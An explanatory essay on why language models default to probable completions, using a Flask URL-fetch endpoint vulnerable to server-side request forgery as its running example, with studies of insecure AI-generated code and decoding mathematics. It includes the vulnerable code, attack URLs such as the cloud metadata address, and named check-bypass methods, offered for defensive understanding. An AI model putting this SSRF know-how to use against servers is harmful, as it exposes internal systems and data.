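# Why language models default to the most probable completion, and how that can favour working code over secure code

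## What a language model predicts and what secure code requires

A large language model is a program that takes in text and assigns probabilities to what might come next. Assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models. Developers build a model by adjusting billions of numbers, called parameters, until its predictions fit an enormous body of existing text. That text includes a lot of code, so the model can write software as well as emails. Many people now describe the software they want in a sentence or two, try the result, and keep it if it works.

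Code that works can still be open to attack. One common explanation for why language models write insecure code is that they produce what was typical in their training text, where quick working code is more common than careful code. To judge this explanation, we need to know fairly precisely what a model predicts and how secure code differs from code that merely runs.

### From one token to a whole program

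Language models process and generate text as tokens. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) defines a token as a word or part of a word. In code, a token may also be a bracket or a few spaces of indentation. Given some text, the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, and these probabilities sum to one. After the Python fragment `requests.get(`, a typical model would assign a high probability to `url` and almost none to `banana`.

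To produce a longer text, software picks one token, appends it, and runs the model again on the extended text. (It can take the likeliest token every time, which is greedy decoding, or draw at random, with a setting called temperature to concentrate or spread the draw.) The chain rule of probability turns these single steps into the probability of a whole output. For a prompt $c$ and an output of $T$ tokens,

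$$P(x_1,\dots,x_T \mid c)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}P(x_t \mid c,\,x_1,\dots,x_{t-1}).$$

The probability of a sequence is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each conditional on the tokens before it, so three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 have a combined probability of 0.36. Because no probability exceeds one, an extra token never raises the product and nearly always lowers it. Raw probability is therefore a poor way to compare functions of different lengths, such as one with a security check and a shorter one without it.

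Training sets the parameters, and nobody has to mark the answers. The procedure in lecture slides from Vassar College (2025) is short: take a body of text, have the model predict the next word at each position, and shift the parameters so that the error shrinks. The right answer is simply the word that does come next. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) writes the objective as the sum of the log-probabilities of the actual tokens, which training pushes up. Reverse the sign, average over the tokens, and the result is the cross-entropy loss, which training pushes down:

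$$L(\theta)=-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log P_\theta(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1}).$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the parameters. With natural logarithms, a token the model gave probability 0.5 has a loss of about 0.69, and one it gave probability 0.01 has a loss of about 4.6.

On average, this loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the text. Suppose that in a recurring situation 80 of every 100 programmers write one continuation and 20 write another. A model that predicts 80% and 20% has an average loss of 0.50 there. One that predicts 90% and 10% has an average loss of 0.54, because exaggerating the majority increases the loss. The formula does not account for the quality of the common continuation.

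This describes pretraining, the first and by far the largest stage. It produces a base model, which, according to *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), treats an instruction as text to complete and not as a command. Everything after that is post-training, and *Controllable AI* (2026) describes the usual two steps. Supervised fine-tuning uses the same kind of loss on a much smaller, curated set of requests and good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model then generates its own answers instead of learning from fixed ones, and training favours those that receive a high reward. The reward may be based on human preferences or on something a machine can check, such as whether a test passes. Real recipes have more steps. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open models, describes four rounds of "mid-training", which continue the pretraining objective on about 1.9 trillion tokens of more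 carefully curated data. A finished assistant is therefore no longer a pure predictor of internet text, and the argument depends a good deal on how far the later stages move it from being one.

### An endpoint that works

Take a request that a programmer could plausibly type: "write an endpoint that fetches a URL supplied by the user". An endpoint is an address on a web server to which other programs send requests. A chat application needs one like this to show previews of links. In Python, with the Flask web framework and the `requests` library, and leaving out the import lines, a short answer is:

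```python
@app.get("/fetch")
def fetch():
    url = request.args["url"]
    return requests.get(url, timeout=10).text
```

Anyone who gives the endpoint the address of a news site gets the page back. But the server makes the request, and a server can usually reach places that an outsider cannot. In an attack called server-side request forgery (SSRF), an attacker submits `http://localhost/admin`, and the server opens its own administration page and returns the contents. MDN's *Server Side Request Forgery (SSRF)* explains the attack with almost the same endpoint, one that fetches images. On a cloud machine, the attacker may instead submit `http://169.254.169.254/`, where most providers keep a metadata service with sensitive information, as the security organisation OWASP notes in *A10:2021* (2021). A firewall around the network does not stop the attack, because the request starts behind it.

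The weakness has its own entry, MITRE's *CWE-918*, in a public catalogue that the American nonprofit MITRE maintains. One of the entry's examples is a toolkit for language models that attackers exploited in April 2026 to scan for open ports. The entry also warns about `file://` addresses, which can make a server read its own disk. (Python's `requests` refuses these; the PHP function in MITRE's sample code accepts them.)

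A more careful answer checks the address first:

```python
def is_public(host):
    found = socket.getaddrinfo(host, None)
    return all(ipaddress.ip_address(f[4][0]).is_global for f in found)

@app.get("/fetch")
def fetch():
    url = request.args["url"]
    parts = urlparse(url)
    if (parts.scheme != "https" or not parts.hostname
            or not is_public(parts.hostname)):
        abort(400)
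    return requests.get(url, timeout=10, allow_redirects=False).text
```

The helper looks up the host name's IP addresses and accepts the name only if all of them are public. The endpoint also requires HTTPS and does not follow redirects, since an attacker's public site could otherwise redirect the request to `localhost`. The two versions return the same page for most ordinary links, but the HTTPS and redirect restrictions make the second version slightly less functional.

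Even the second version is incomplete. Include Security's *Mitigating SSRF in 2023* (2023) analyses a similar endpoint and describes three ways to bypass its check, all of which exploit the gap between the check and the request. The first is redirects, which the code above prevents. The second is DNS rebinding, in which the attacker's domain name points to a harmless address when the check looks it up and to an internal one when the library looks it up again a moment later. The third is a parsing mismatch, since the code that parses the URL for the check may identify a different host from the code that parses it for the request. A developer can address these by connecting only to the exact address that passed the check, or by running the fetcher on a network from which it can reach nothing internal. Both versions also have a separate problem, because they return a stranger's page, including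 its scripts, as if it belonged to the site.

The usual advice is to permit only a fixed list of destinations, as MITRE's corrected sample does. A fixed list doesn't suit a request for code that lets the user choose the destination. For products that must reach arbitrary addresses, MITRE suggests a list of forbidden addresses instead, rates its effectiveness "moderate" and says it might be the strongest option available. OWASP tells developers not to use a deny list to mitigate SSRF. The one-sentence request therefore involves a design decision that it doesn't mention and on which two standard references disagree.

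### Why ordinary use does not show the difference

*An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code* (2026) separates functional correctness, which is the intended input–output behaviour, from security correctness, which concerns properties such as confidentiality and integrity under attack. One successful fetch shows that the endpoint can fetch, but even many successful fetches can't show that it is safe, because it must be safe for every URL an attacker might choose. Full functional correctness also covers many inputs, but users run into functional failures and complain about them, whereas a missing address check causes no error in normal use.

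Programmers use functional tests to check that code works. These tests run the code on ordinary inputs and compare the results with the expected ones, whereas a security test runs it on an attacker's input. For the endpoint, a functional test would request a public page and check the returned text. A security test would submit the metadata address and pass only if the server refused to fetch it.

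*Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) presents a set of coding tasks built on this distinction, using programs with known vulnerabilities. Each task has functional tests that pass on both the vulnerable and the repaired program, and security tests that fail on the vulnerable program and pass on the repaired one. One task, close to the running example, uses LocalAI, an application that serves AI models and installs them from a URL the user supplies. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol, working as a coding agent (a model that edits files, runs commands and tests its own work), had to fill in missing code from a specification that did not mention security. Its code passed all 12 functional tests and failed all 11 security tests. Given a `file://` address, the code would read the system's list of user accounts and return it.

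The original repair is a single check that the file is inside the models directory. None of the six models in the study added it. GPT-5.6-Sol tested its code before submitting it, but only on files inside that directory, so the tests could not expose the missing check. The specification was detailed, but it should not have dictated the unrestricted read, because reviewers checked that every specification described the repaired program as well as the vulnerable one.

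Attacks take work to write, so many studies rely on static analysis, in which software searches code for flaws without running it. MITRE describes the usual method as tracing data from a source, where outside input enters, to a sink, where the program acts on it. Such a tool would look for the path in the short endpoint, where the URL goes straight from `request.args` into `requests.get`, and MITRE rates the method's effectiveness against SSRF as high. However, static analysis can flag code that no attack would break, and it misses flaws that match none of its rules. Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues (2026), in *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?*, cite an early study of code from GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant. The analyser CodeQL found the targeted weakness in 18% of samples, and manual inspection found it in 74%. Because the method alone can make a fourfold difference, a percentage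 from static analysis is not comparable with one from live attacks. Santos de Moura and colleagues also point out that a program that does nothing avoids every weakness. A security score therefore means little without a functional score for the same code.

Researchers label the weaknesses they find with numbers from MITRE's catalogue, the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), in which SSRF is number 918. MITRE's *News & Events* (2026) announced version 5.0, which contains 956 weaknesses, in October 2026. An annual Top 25 lists those MITRE considers the most common and impactful. A weakness is a type of mistake, while a vulnerability is a flaw in a particular piece of software that lets an attacker make it do what its owner did not intend. *Cybersecurity Risks of AI-Generated Code* (Ji, Jun and colleagues, 2024) stresses that CWE lists weaknesses, which can lead to vulnerabilities. The short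 endpoint contains CWE-918 wherever it appears, but on an isolated machine with nothing to reach, it may never become a vulnerability.

### The thesis

The user who asks for a URL fetcher does not specify that the server must refuse internal addresses. This is an unstated requirement, a property the user needs or would want but leaves out of the prompt. The thesis is that the model fills such a gap with what was typical in its training data, which produces the default completion. If most public code that fetches a URL looks like the four-line version, the model will tend to write that version, and it will pass the user's own tests.

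Ji and colleagues report that models learn mainly from public open-source code, that the repositories contain known vulnerabilities and largely do not enforce secure practice, and that developers often train models to meet functional benchmarks. But they call it uncertain why models produce insecure code. *Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) provides older evidence, from outside security, that the prediction task affects how a model later behaves. GPT-4 decoded a simple cipher correctly 51% of the time when the answer was a probable sentence and 13% of the time when it was an improbable string of words, although the cipher works identically in both cases. This shows that GPT-4, now several generations old, favoured probable text, but it leaves open whether insecure code is the probable text. The paper's analysis also sets post-training aside.

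People often say that a language model "writes the most probable completion", but measurements can't test this claim until "most probable completion" is defined. It could mean the single text with the highest probability under the chain rule, although a program of any length can be written in so many ways that each exact text is extremely improbable. It could mean the text produced by choosing the most probable token at every step, which may be a different text. Or it could mean the most common kind of solution, measured by adding the probabilities of all the ways to write it. A model could favour the unchecked endpoint in one of these senses and not in another.

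## How a model fills in what the prompt leaves out

All three senses of "most probable completion" depend on the same probabilities, which pretraining pushes towards the frequencies in the training text. When a prompt is vague, the probabilities become an average over all the kinds of text in which such a prompt could appear.

### Why training reproduces frequencies

Take a situation that recurs in the training text, such as the line that follows `url = request.args["url"]`. Let $q(y\mid x)$ be the share of cases in which the continuation $y$ really follows the text $x$, and let $p(y\mid x)$ be the model's probability for it. The average cross-entropy loss in this situation splits into two parts:

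$$-\sum_y q(y\mid x)\log p(y\mid x)=-\sum_y q(y\mid x)\log q(y\mid x)+\sum_y q(y\mid x)\log\frac{q(y\mid x)}{p(y\mid x)}.$$

The first sum on the right is the entropy of the text. It measures how much programmers' choices vary, and training cannot change it. The other sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the real frequencies. Since $\log z\le z-1$ for every positive $z$, we have $\sum q\log(p/q)\le\sum(p-q)=0$, so the divergence is never negative. It is zero only when $p$ equals $q$, so the loss is lowest when the model matches the data. In the earlier 80/20 example, the entropy is 0.50, and the model that predicts 90% adds a divergence of 0.04.

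No real model reaches this minimum. Most long prompts also don't appear in the training text, so the model has no frequencies to match and has to generalise from similar text. The result applies to base models, since post-training optimises for other goals.

### The context that the prompt leaves open

"Write an endpoint that fetches a URL supplied by the user" could introduce a beginner's tutorial, a forum answer or a task in a company's code base. Programmers check the address more often in some of these contexts than in others. If $c$ stands for the context, the law of total probability gives

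$$p(y\mid x)=\sum_c p(c\mid x)\,p(y\mid x,c).$$

The probability of an answer given the prompt is its average probability across possible contexts, with each context weighted by its own probability given the prompt, $p(c\mid x)$. By Bayes' rule, this weight is proportional to $p(x\mid c)\,p(c)$, so a context gets a large weight if it is common in the training text and prompts like this one are common within it.

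The model isn't given labels for these contexts, but a tutorial continues differently from a production module, so a model that picks up on the difference predicts both better. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie et al., 2021) turned this idea into a theory of in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt while its parameters stay fixed. For example, given "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and "Marie Curie was", GPT-3 gave the highest probability to "Polish". In the theory, every training document has a hidden "concept", such as the usual order of facts in a short biography, that governs which tokens tend to follow which. To predict the document well, a model must infer the concept from the text so far. Its prediction is then the formula above, with an integral in place of the sum.

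Xie and colleagues proved that a wrong concept's influence shrinks exponentially as the prompt gains examples. After $n$ examples, its weight relative to the right concept is roughly $e^{nr}$, where $r$ is a negative number. This result requires each example to carry more information about the concept than the prompt's odd format destroys (real documents seldom list unrelated people and their nationalities). They also trained small networks on artificial documents of this kind, and accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples.

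A one-sentence coding request has no examples, so little in it shifts the model's probabilities away from the frequencies in the training text. The prior, meaning the probabilities a model gives to possible outputs before anything in the prompt favours one over another, matters most in this case. But a blog post from the Stanford AI Lab describes prompting as "locating" a concept the model already has, and suggests that every part of a prompt can help, including its formatting. By the same logic, a file name or an import line could make production code more likely.

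The theory assumes a model that fits its training distribution exactly, and the proof covers only an artificial kind of document. *AutoElicit* (2024) cites research from the same year in which language models violated the martingale property, which requires that a learner's predictions stay the same on average as it reads further examples drawn from those predictions. A Bayesian learner must satisfy this property when the order of the examples carries no information, so the violation is evidence against the claim that models literally perform Bayesian updating. The mixture formula doesn't depend on that claim. It is true of the training text by the rules of probability, so it also holds for a model that matches the text, whether or not anything inside the model represents contexts. Ku and colleagues add that a Bayesian model is useful even for a system that only approximates it, because the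 deviations show which behaviour needs another explanation.

The URL request shows how the formula works. All the figures here are invented. Suppose 85% of the matching contexts are tutorials, of which 5% check the address, and 15% are production code, of which 60% do. The probability of a check is

$$0.85\times0.05+0.15\times0.60=0.0425+0.09=0.1325,$$

or about 13%. Now suppose the user asks for "an endpoint in our customer portal that fetches a URL supplied by the user, with tests, following the conventions of the existing services". The request still doesn't mention security, but people rarely write this way in tutorials. If the weights become 30% and 70%, the probability is

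$$0.30\times0.05+0.70\times0.60=0.015+0.42=0.435,$$

or about 44%. That takes a strong cue. The odds of production code to tutorials rise from 15:85 to 70:30, so the added wording must be about 13 times as common in production contexts as in tutorials.

Even if it were certain that the code was for production, the figure would rise only to 60%, because 40% of production code in this example also lacks the check. To raise it further, the prompt has to change what the model writes within that context, as an explicit request for secure code may do. At both 13% and 44%, code without the check is still more common, so a procedure that always returned the most common kind of solution would leave the check out both times.

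The calculation also assumes that the model spreads probability over possible contexts as widely as the prompt warrants. Older models often didn't do this with ordinary language. Wildenburg, Hanna and Pezzelle (2024), in *Do Pre-Trained Language Models Detect and Understand Semantic Underspecification?*, paired sentences such as "Don't spend too much", which leaves open what not to spend, with versions that specified this. The models they tested, mostly base models such as Llama 2 and Mistral, showed little uncertainty about the vague versions and treated them much like the specific ones. If code models do the same, the most likely context influences the output even more than its frequency would suggest.

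### Why the typical answer need not be the best one

Pretraining weights every token equally, so a wrong prediction about an address check adds the same loss whether the code protects a bank or displays photos. The file also rarely shows the consequences of omitting the check. If one unchecked endpoint in a thousand leads to a breach, the other 999 remain in public repositories as examples of working code, and the one that was breached looks just like them.

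To find the best answer, we also need to consider the consequences. Decision theory does this by calculating the expected loss of each possible answer. We multiply the loss it would cause in each context by the probability of that context, then add up the results. "Loss" here means the user's loss, in money or trouble, not the training loss. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 85% of the people who make the request want a throwaway demo and 15% will put the code into production. In production, an endpoint without the check has a 1% chance of a breach that costs 50,000 dollars, so the expected loss is 500 dollars. The check reduces the chance to 0.1%, but costs 20 dollars in extra reading, testing and rejected links. In the demo, a breach is so unlikely and so harmless that its expected cost is one cent.

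| Expected cost in dollars | Demo (85%) | Production (15%) | Average |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Without the check | 0.01 | 500 | 75.01 |
| With the check | 20 | 70 | 27.50 |

Including the check is better on average, although 85% of users would be better off without it. With these costs, it is worth including if more than about 4% of users will use the code in production. A model that follows frequencies would leave it out of most answers, because the frequencies don't reflect the 500 dollars.

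If a breach costs 5,000 dollars instead of 50,000, leaving out the check becomes cheaper, at an average of 7.51 dollars compared with 20.75 for including it. So the argument shows only that the typical answer and the best one can differ, not that more security is always better.

Someone who wants to try out an idea for an afternoon, or to learn how the `requests` library works, may want exactly the four-line version. The checked version would get in the way, because it blocks requests to a test server on the developer's own machine. The default completion is correct for that user, but someone building a customer portal may type the same sentence and get the same unchecked code.

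The proportions of tutorial and production code in the training text also need not match the proportions of users who want each. People publish tutorials for others to read, while much production code is private. Tutorials could therefore make up 85% of the matching text even if most people who type the request intend to deploy the result, and pretraining offers no way to correct for this mismatch.

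### What models do with unstated requirements

Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *What Prompts Don't Say*, measured how often models meet requirements that the prompt leaves out. They collected 60 plausible requirements for three tasks: explaining code, giving travel advice and writing product descriptions. Some came from published prompts and others from a language model, and the team kept only those that at least one of three human annotators found important. Each prompt stated 10 of the 20 requirements for its task, rotated so that every requirement appeared in some prompts and was missing from others. Scripts and a language-model judge checked the answers, and the judge agreed with human reviewers 95.6% of the time.

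Models fill many gaps in a prompt the way a user would want. In 41.1% of cases, they met an unstated requirement with at least 98% accuracy. But leaving a requirement out lowered accuracy by 22.6% on average, and by 93.1% in the worst case. Models reached the 98% level for 70.7% of format requirements, such as opening with a summary, but for only 22.9% of conditional requirements, such as warning about the weather when it matters. An address check looks more like a conditional requirement, because it makes a difference only for unusual inputs.

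Yang and colleagues think models do well on format because post-training has given them good formatting habits. If so, a default completion reflects post-training as well as the frequencies in the pretraining text. They also point out that developers easily overlook critical requirements that models rarely violate, because a few sample answers will probably contain no violation.

Accuracy on unstated requirements was also less stable across successive versions of the same model, falling by more than 20% for 5.9% of them, nearly twice the share for stated requirements. Between the May and August 2024 versions of GPT-4o, for example, answers became 48% less likely to be easy to skim. A developer whose model happens to add address checks could lose them in an update even if the prompt stays the same. Stating every requirement doesn't fully solve the problem, because accuracy on the stated requirements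 fell by as much as 19% as the list grew longer.

These percentages depend on the choice of the 60 requirements, and no task involved writing code. The 41.1% figure comes from Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-4o and o3-mini, which are well behind current models. The reasoning model o3-mini did best, at 44.7%, and Yang and colleagues suggest that it may use its extra computation to infer what the user needs.

A model's wrong assumption can be hard for the user to correct later. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban and Hayashi (2025) tested 15 models on six tasks, including writing Python functions and database queries. They split complete instructions into pieces and had a simulated user reveal at most one piece per turn. The models averaged 90% with the whole instruction at once and 65% with the pieces. They tended to fill in missing details early, propose a full solution and then rely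 too heavily on it when the real details arrived. The study did not measure security, but the result suggests that "this will run on our company network" may have less effect in the third message than in the first.

### When the prompt does settle the answer

In the cipher experiment described earlier, the prompt fully determines the answer, since each coded message has exactly one correct decoding. GPT-4 still found that decoding far more often when it was a probable sentence. In one error, the correct decoding was "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning", and GPT-4 produced "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet", which is fluent English but has little to do with the message.

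Bayes' rule offers an explanation. The probability of an answer given the prompt is proportional to the probability of the prompt given that answer, multiplied by the answer's overall probability. For a perfect decoder, the first factor is zero for every answer but one, so it doesn't matter how common the answer is. A model that decodes imperfectly is left with several candidates and tends to choose the most common one. McCoy and colleagues found the same pattern when GPT-4 reversed lists of words. It was right 97% of the time when the result was a probable sentence and 53% when it was an improbable one. Ku and colleagues found a larger gap when GPT-4 counted the letters in a list. It was right 97% of the time when the answer was 30 and 17% when it was 29, presumably because people write the number 30 more often.

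Since then, companies have trained models to reason at length before they answer. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, repeated some of the tests on a preview version of o1, OpenAI's first such model. Reasoning weakened the effect but did not remove it. The model's accuracy on the cipher was much higher than GPT-4's, but it still ranged from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable. The model also generated more reasoning tokens when the answer was improbable. It did about as well on rare versions of common tasks, such as forming an acronym from the second letter of each word, as on the common versions, except when the researchers made the tasks harder. Because o1 is now two years old, these results don't show how large the effect is in current models.

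A model that reasons better can rule out a wrong decoding of a cipher, because the prompt contains everything needed to do so. The prompt doesn't give it the same grounds to reject a URL fetcher that doesn't check the URLs, since that code satisfies the literal request. Progress on ciphers therefore may not carry over to unstated requirements. It would help if the model also reasoned about where the code will run, and Yang and colleagues suggest something similar about o3-mini.

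### Flawed code in the prompt

If the prompt determines the weights in the mixture formula, bad code in the prompt should make further bad code more likely. Chen, Tworek and colleagues tested this on Codex, an early OpenAI model for programming, in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021). For 30 of 158 short Python problems, they wrote solutions with subtle bugs, such as a loop that stops one step too early. They then put three solved problems before each new one, with correct solutions in some prompts and buggy solutions in others.

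Codex wrote worse code after buggy examples than after clean ones, and the gap grew with model size, although larger models still wrote more correct code in both cases. Telling the model to write correct code even if the earlier code had bugs helped only a little. *Inverse Scaling* (2023), a study of tasks on which larger models do worse, attributes the widening gap to the training text, in which buggy code tends to be followed by more buggy code. Larger models are better at predicting that text, so they reproduce the pattern more faithfully.

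Chen and colleagues used the result to distinguish a model that cannot do something from one that can but does not. They define a model as misaligned if it produces one output when the user would prefer another, even though it can produce the preferred output and can tell when users want each. Codex wrote better code after clean examples, so it was capable of producing the preferred output. The evidence that it could tell the situations apart is weaker, because the researchers assumed that a little fine-tuning would teach it to recognise the instruction. They also considered whether the buggy prompts were so unusual that they disrupted the model, but thought this unlikely because GitHub contains a lot of poor code and they had chosen common kinds of bugs. They expected insecure code in a prompt to make the model more likely to write insecure code in the same way.

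Later experiments on ordinary bugs suggest that models can also rely on defaults without a bad example to copy. In *Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs* (2023), four small models had to finish functions whose opening lines contained a potential bug. On one set of problems, the models solved 41.1–54.9% on the first attempt when the opening lines were clean, but only 0.5–3.1% when they contained the potential bug. The models often wrote the same continuation for both versions. The researchers conjectured that the models ignored the small change and fell back on common patterns. If so, they failed because the prompt influenced them too little, whereas Codex had followed the buggy examples too closely.

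In *LLMs are Bug Replicators*, Guo, Ye and colleagues (2025) took 546 documented bugs from public Java projects and gave seven models only the code before each faulty line, so the prompt did not contain the bug. They then compared the model's next line with the faulty original and with the later repair. On average, the models produced 151 correct lines and 149 buggy ones. Of the buggy lines, 44.44% were identical to the historical mistake, and for GPT-4o the figure was 82.61%.

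The prompts did not contain those mistakes, so the models may have memorised the faulty versions, which were public for years. Or the mistake may be the natural thing to write at that point, which would explain why a human programmer wrote it too. Both explanations fit the idea of a default completion. But Guo and colleagues chose places where a programmer had made a mistake, so their results are weak evidence of how often models write bugs in general. They also judged the lines by textual similarity, because a single line can't run on its own.

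The most direct test of whether models copy vulnerabilities from their prompts found hardly any copying. Wu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, took 200 C and C++ functions with known vulnerabilities and their repaired versions. They showed each of six models one version and asked for a function that solved a different problem in the same programming style. A language model then judged whether the new code contained the same type of weakness. It found the weakness in 45.4% of functions written after a repaired example and 48.7% of those written after a vulnerable one. The models included Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, and none showed a significant difference individually. Three other prompts gave similar results, including one with an instruction to imitate the example's patterns exactly. Wu, Li and colleagues concluded that modern models resist picking up vulnerabilities from a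 single example.

The result does not rule out a small effect. With 200 functions in each condition, a difference for one model must be about ten percentage points to be statistically significant, and the largest was 5.5. All six models also had a higher rate after the vulnerable example, but they used the same 200 functions, so these are not six independent tests.

The result does not contradict the Codex experiment. Codex was given three flawed examples, while these models were given one, and Codex had far less post-training. A vulnerable function also often differs from its repaired version by only a line or two. In the mixture formula, the two versions give almost the same evidence about who is writing and for what purpose, so replacing one with the other should barely change the weights or the output.

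Wu, Li and colleagues attribute the flaws to tendencies the models learned in training, which fits the similar flaw rates after both kinds of example. But their experiment had no condition without an example, so it can't show whether giving a repaired function helps more than giving no example. The 45% figure also depends on a language-model judge that was told which weakness to look for, which may have led it to report too many flaws.

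## How sampling turns probabilities into one answer, with passwords as an example

A model that gives an address check a probability of 13% still has to return one program, with or without the check. Decoding is the procedure that turns the probabilities into one output. The same model can include the check in 13% of its answers, in 2% or in none, depending on decoding settings that most users never see.

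### Three meanings of "most probable"

Suppose a model has just written `url = request.args["url"]` and can continue in only five ways. The figures are invented for this example and separate from the 13%.

| Next line | First token | Rest of the line | Whole line |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Fetch the page, wording A | 0.6 (`return`) | 0.4 | 0.24 |
| Fetch the page, wording B | 0.6 (`return`) | 0.3 | 0.18 |
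| Fetch the page, wording C | 0.6 (`return`) | 0.3 | 0.18 |
| Check the address, usual wording | 0.4 (`if`) | 0.9 | 0.36 |
| Check the address, other wording | 0.4 (`if`) | 0.1 | 0.04 |

The most probable whole line is the usual check, at 36%. Greedy decoding, which takes the most probable token at every step, never reaches it. It starts with `return`, because 0.6 is more than 0.4, and then takes wording A, which has a probability of only 24%. The most common kind of line is a fetch without a check, at 60% in total, although none of its wordings is as probable as the usual check. In symbols, for a prompt $c$, an output $y$ and a kind of solution $k$, the three quantities are

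$$\arg\max_y P(y\mid c),\qquad x_t=\arg\max_v P(v\mid c,x_1,\dots,x_{t-1}),\qquad \arg\max_k\sum_{y\in k}P(y\mid c).$$

Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, calls greedy decoding myopic, because maximising each factor of a product in turn does not maximise the product. Greedy decoding can also miss the most common kind of solution. If half of the unchecked lines began with `return` and half with `response`, each token would have a probability of 0.3, so greedy decoding would choose `if` and write a check, although 60% of the lines have none.

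Greedy decoding gives the same answer every time only if the model's parameters, the prompt, the decoding settings and the numerical environment all stay fixed, as *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains. Greedy decoding is rare in practice, according to *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025). Most systems draw tokens at random.

Sampling a token is like throwing a dart at random at a line cut into pieces, each as long as one token's probability. In the example, the dart lands on `if` 40% of the time, and the usual wording follows in 90% of those cases. The usual check therefore appears in 36% of outputs, which is its probability under the chain rule. The same reasoning works for outputs of any length, so plain sampling, one token at a time, reproduces the model's distribution over whole programs. If that distribution matched the training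 text, the check would appear as often as programmers write it in the contexts that fit the prompt, but a user who asks once gets a single draw.

### Temperature and top-p

Temperature changes the probabilities before the draw. For each token $v$, the model computes a score $z_v$, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. With temperature $T$,

$$P_T(v)=\frac{\exp(z_v/T)}{\sum_u\exp(z_u/T)}\;\propto\;P_1(v)^{1/T}.$$

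A temperature of $T=1$ leaves the probabilities unchanged. Setting $T=0.5$ squares each probability and rescales the results to sum to one, which makes large probabilities larger and small ones smaller. Sampling approaches greedy decoding as $T$ approaches zero, and all tokens approach equal probability as $T$ grows.

Now treat the address check as one choice between two tokens. The earlier figure of 13.25% becomes

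$$\frac{0.1325^2}{0.1325^2+0.8675^2}\approx0.023,$$

or about 2%. The table applies the same formula to the three probabilities from the previous section: 13% for the bare request, 44% for the request that mentions a customer portal, and 60% if the code is certainly for production.

| Probability of a check | $T=1$ | $T=0.7$ | $T=0.5$ | Greedy |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Bare request | 13% | 6% | 2% | 0% |
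| Customer portal | 44% | 41% | 37% | 0% |
| Certainly production | 60% | 64% | 69% | 100% |

Lowering the temperature makes the most probable completion even more likely. The check therefore appears less often after the bare request, where most matching code omits it, and more often after a prompt for which most matching code includes it.

Many systems also cut off improbable tokens. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, proposed top-p sampling, which keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least $p$, rescales those probabilities and draws from the set. Typical values of $p$ are between 0.9 and 0.95. Aboulalaâ illustrates why the cutoff is useful with a case where implausible tokens share 3% of the probability at each step. A text of 500 tokens will then almost certainly contain one, and the model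 has to continue from it.

In the two-way example, top-p sampling with $p=0.95$ keeps the checked version, which has 13%, because the unchecked version's 87% is below 95%. But systems usually apply temperature first. Setting $T=0.5$ raises the unchecked version to 98% and leaves the checked version with 2%. Top-p then removes the checked version, because the unchecked version exceeds 95% by itself.

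In real code, no single token determines whether a check appears. A programmer can put the check in a helper function, in the endpoint or in a library call, and can write it in many ways. An early token such as `import ipaddress` may raise the probability of a check many lines later. Temperature also acts on each step separately, not on whole programs. In the five-line example, a temperature of 0.5 lowers the share of checks from 40% to 31%, whereas squaring and rescaling the probabilities of the five complete lines would raise it to 52%. The two-way calculation shows which way temperature shifts a single choice, but it can't be used to predict how often a real model will write secure code.

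### Why the most probable whole output is often useless

No standard decoding method finds the most probable whole output, because there are too many outputs to compare. Beam search comes closer than greedy decoding by keeping several of the best partial outputs at each step. *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors* (Stahlberg and Byrne, 2019) introduced a search method that does find the most probable output, and applied it to an English-to-German translation model. For more than half of the sentences, the model's most probable translation was empty.

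The same happens in general language models. In *MAP's not dead yet*, Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023) used exact search to find the most probable answer to each of 1,000 instructions. That answer was empty for 70.7% of the instructions with the base model LLaMA-7B, and for 16% and 7.7% with two versions fine-tuned to follow instructions. When the base model's most probable answer was not empty, the prompt was usually a factual question with one right answer.

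Good answers to an open question share their probability among a vast number of wordings, so even a model with no errors can rank a single bad text, such as an empty answer, above every good one. Yoshida and colleagues imagine a scientific paper with $2^{100}$ equally good abstracts. If ten bad texts replace even one training example in a trillion, a perfectly trained model must rank each of the ten above every good abstract. Sampling from that model would still return a bad text only once in a trillion draws.

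Eikema and Aziz (2020), in *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, measured how widely translation models spread their probability. They drew 1,000 samples for each sentence and added up the probabilities of the distinct translations among them. On text like the training data, the total averaged between 16% and 58%, depending on the language pair. On less familiar text in Nepali and Sinhala, it was below 1%. For 7% to 29% of the familiar sentences, the samples included an empty translation, but only about once in 1,000. Eikema and Aziz conclude that the most probable translation is "essentially arbitrary". The samples matched the training data fairly well in length and word choice. Beam search matched it less well and usually produced shorter translations.

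With longer texts, searching for high probability also leads to repetition. Holtzman and colleagues had GPT-2 Large, a base model from 2019, continue 5,000 web pages for up to 200 tokens. With greedy decoding, 73.66% of the continuations ended in a loop, compared with 0.28% of the human originals and 0.36% with top-p sampling at 0.95. Each time a phrase was repeated, it became more likely to be repeated again. When beam search kept 64 or more candidates, the model tended to stop immediately.

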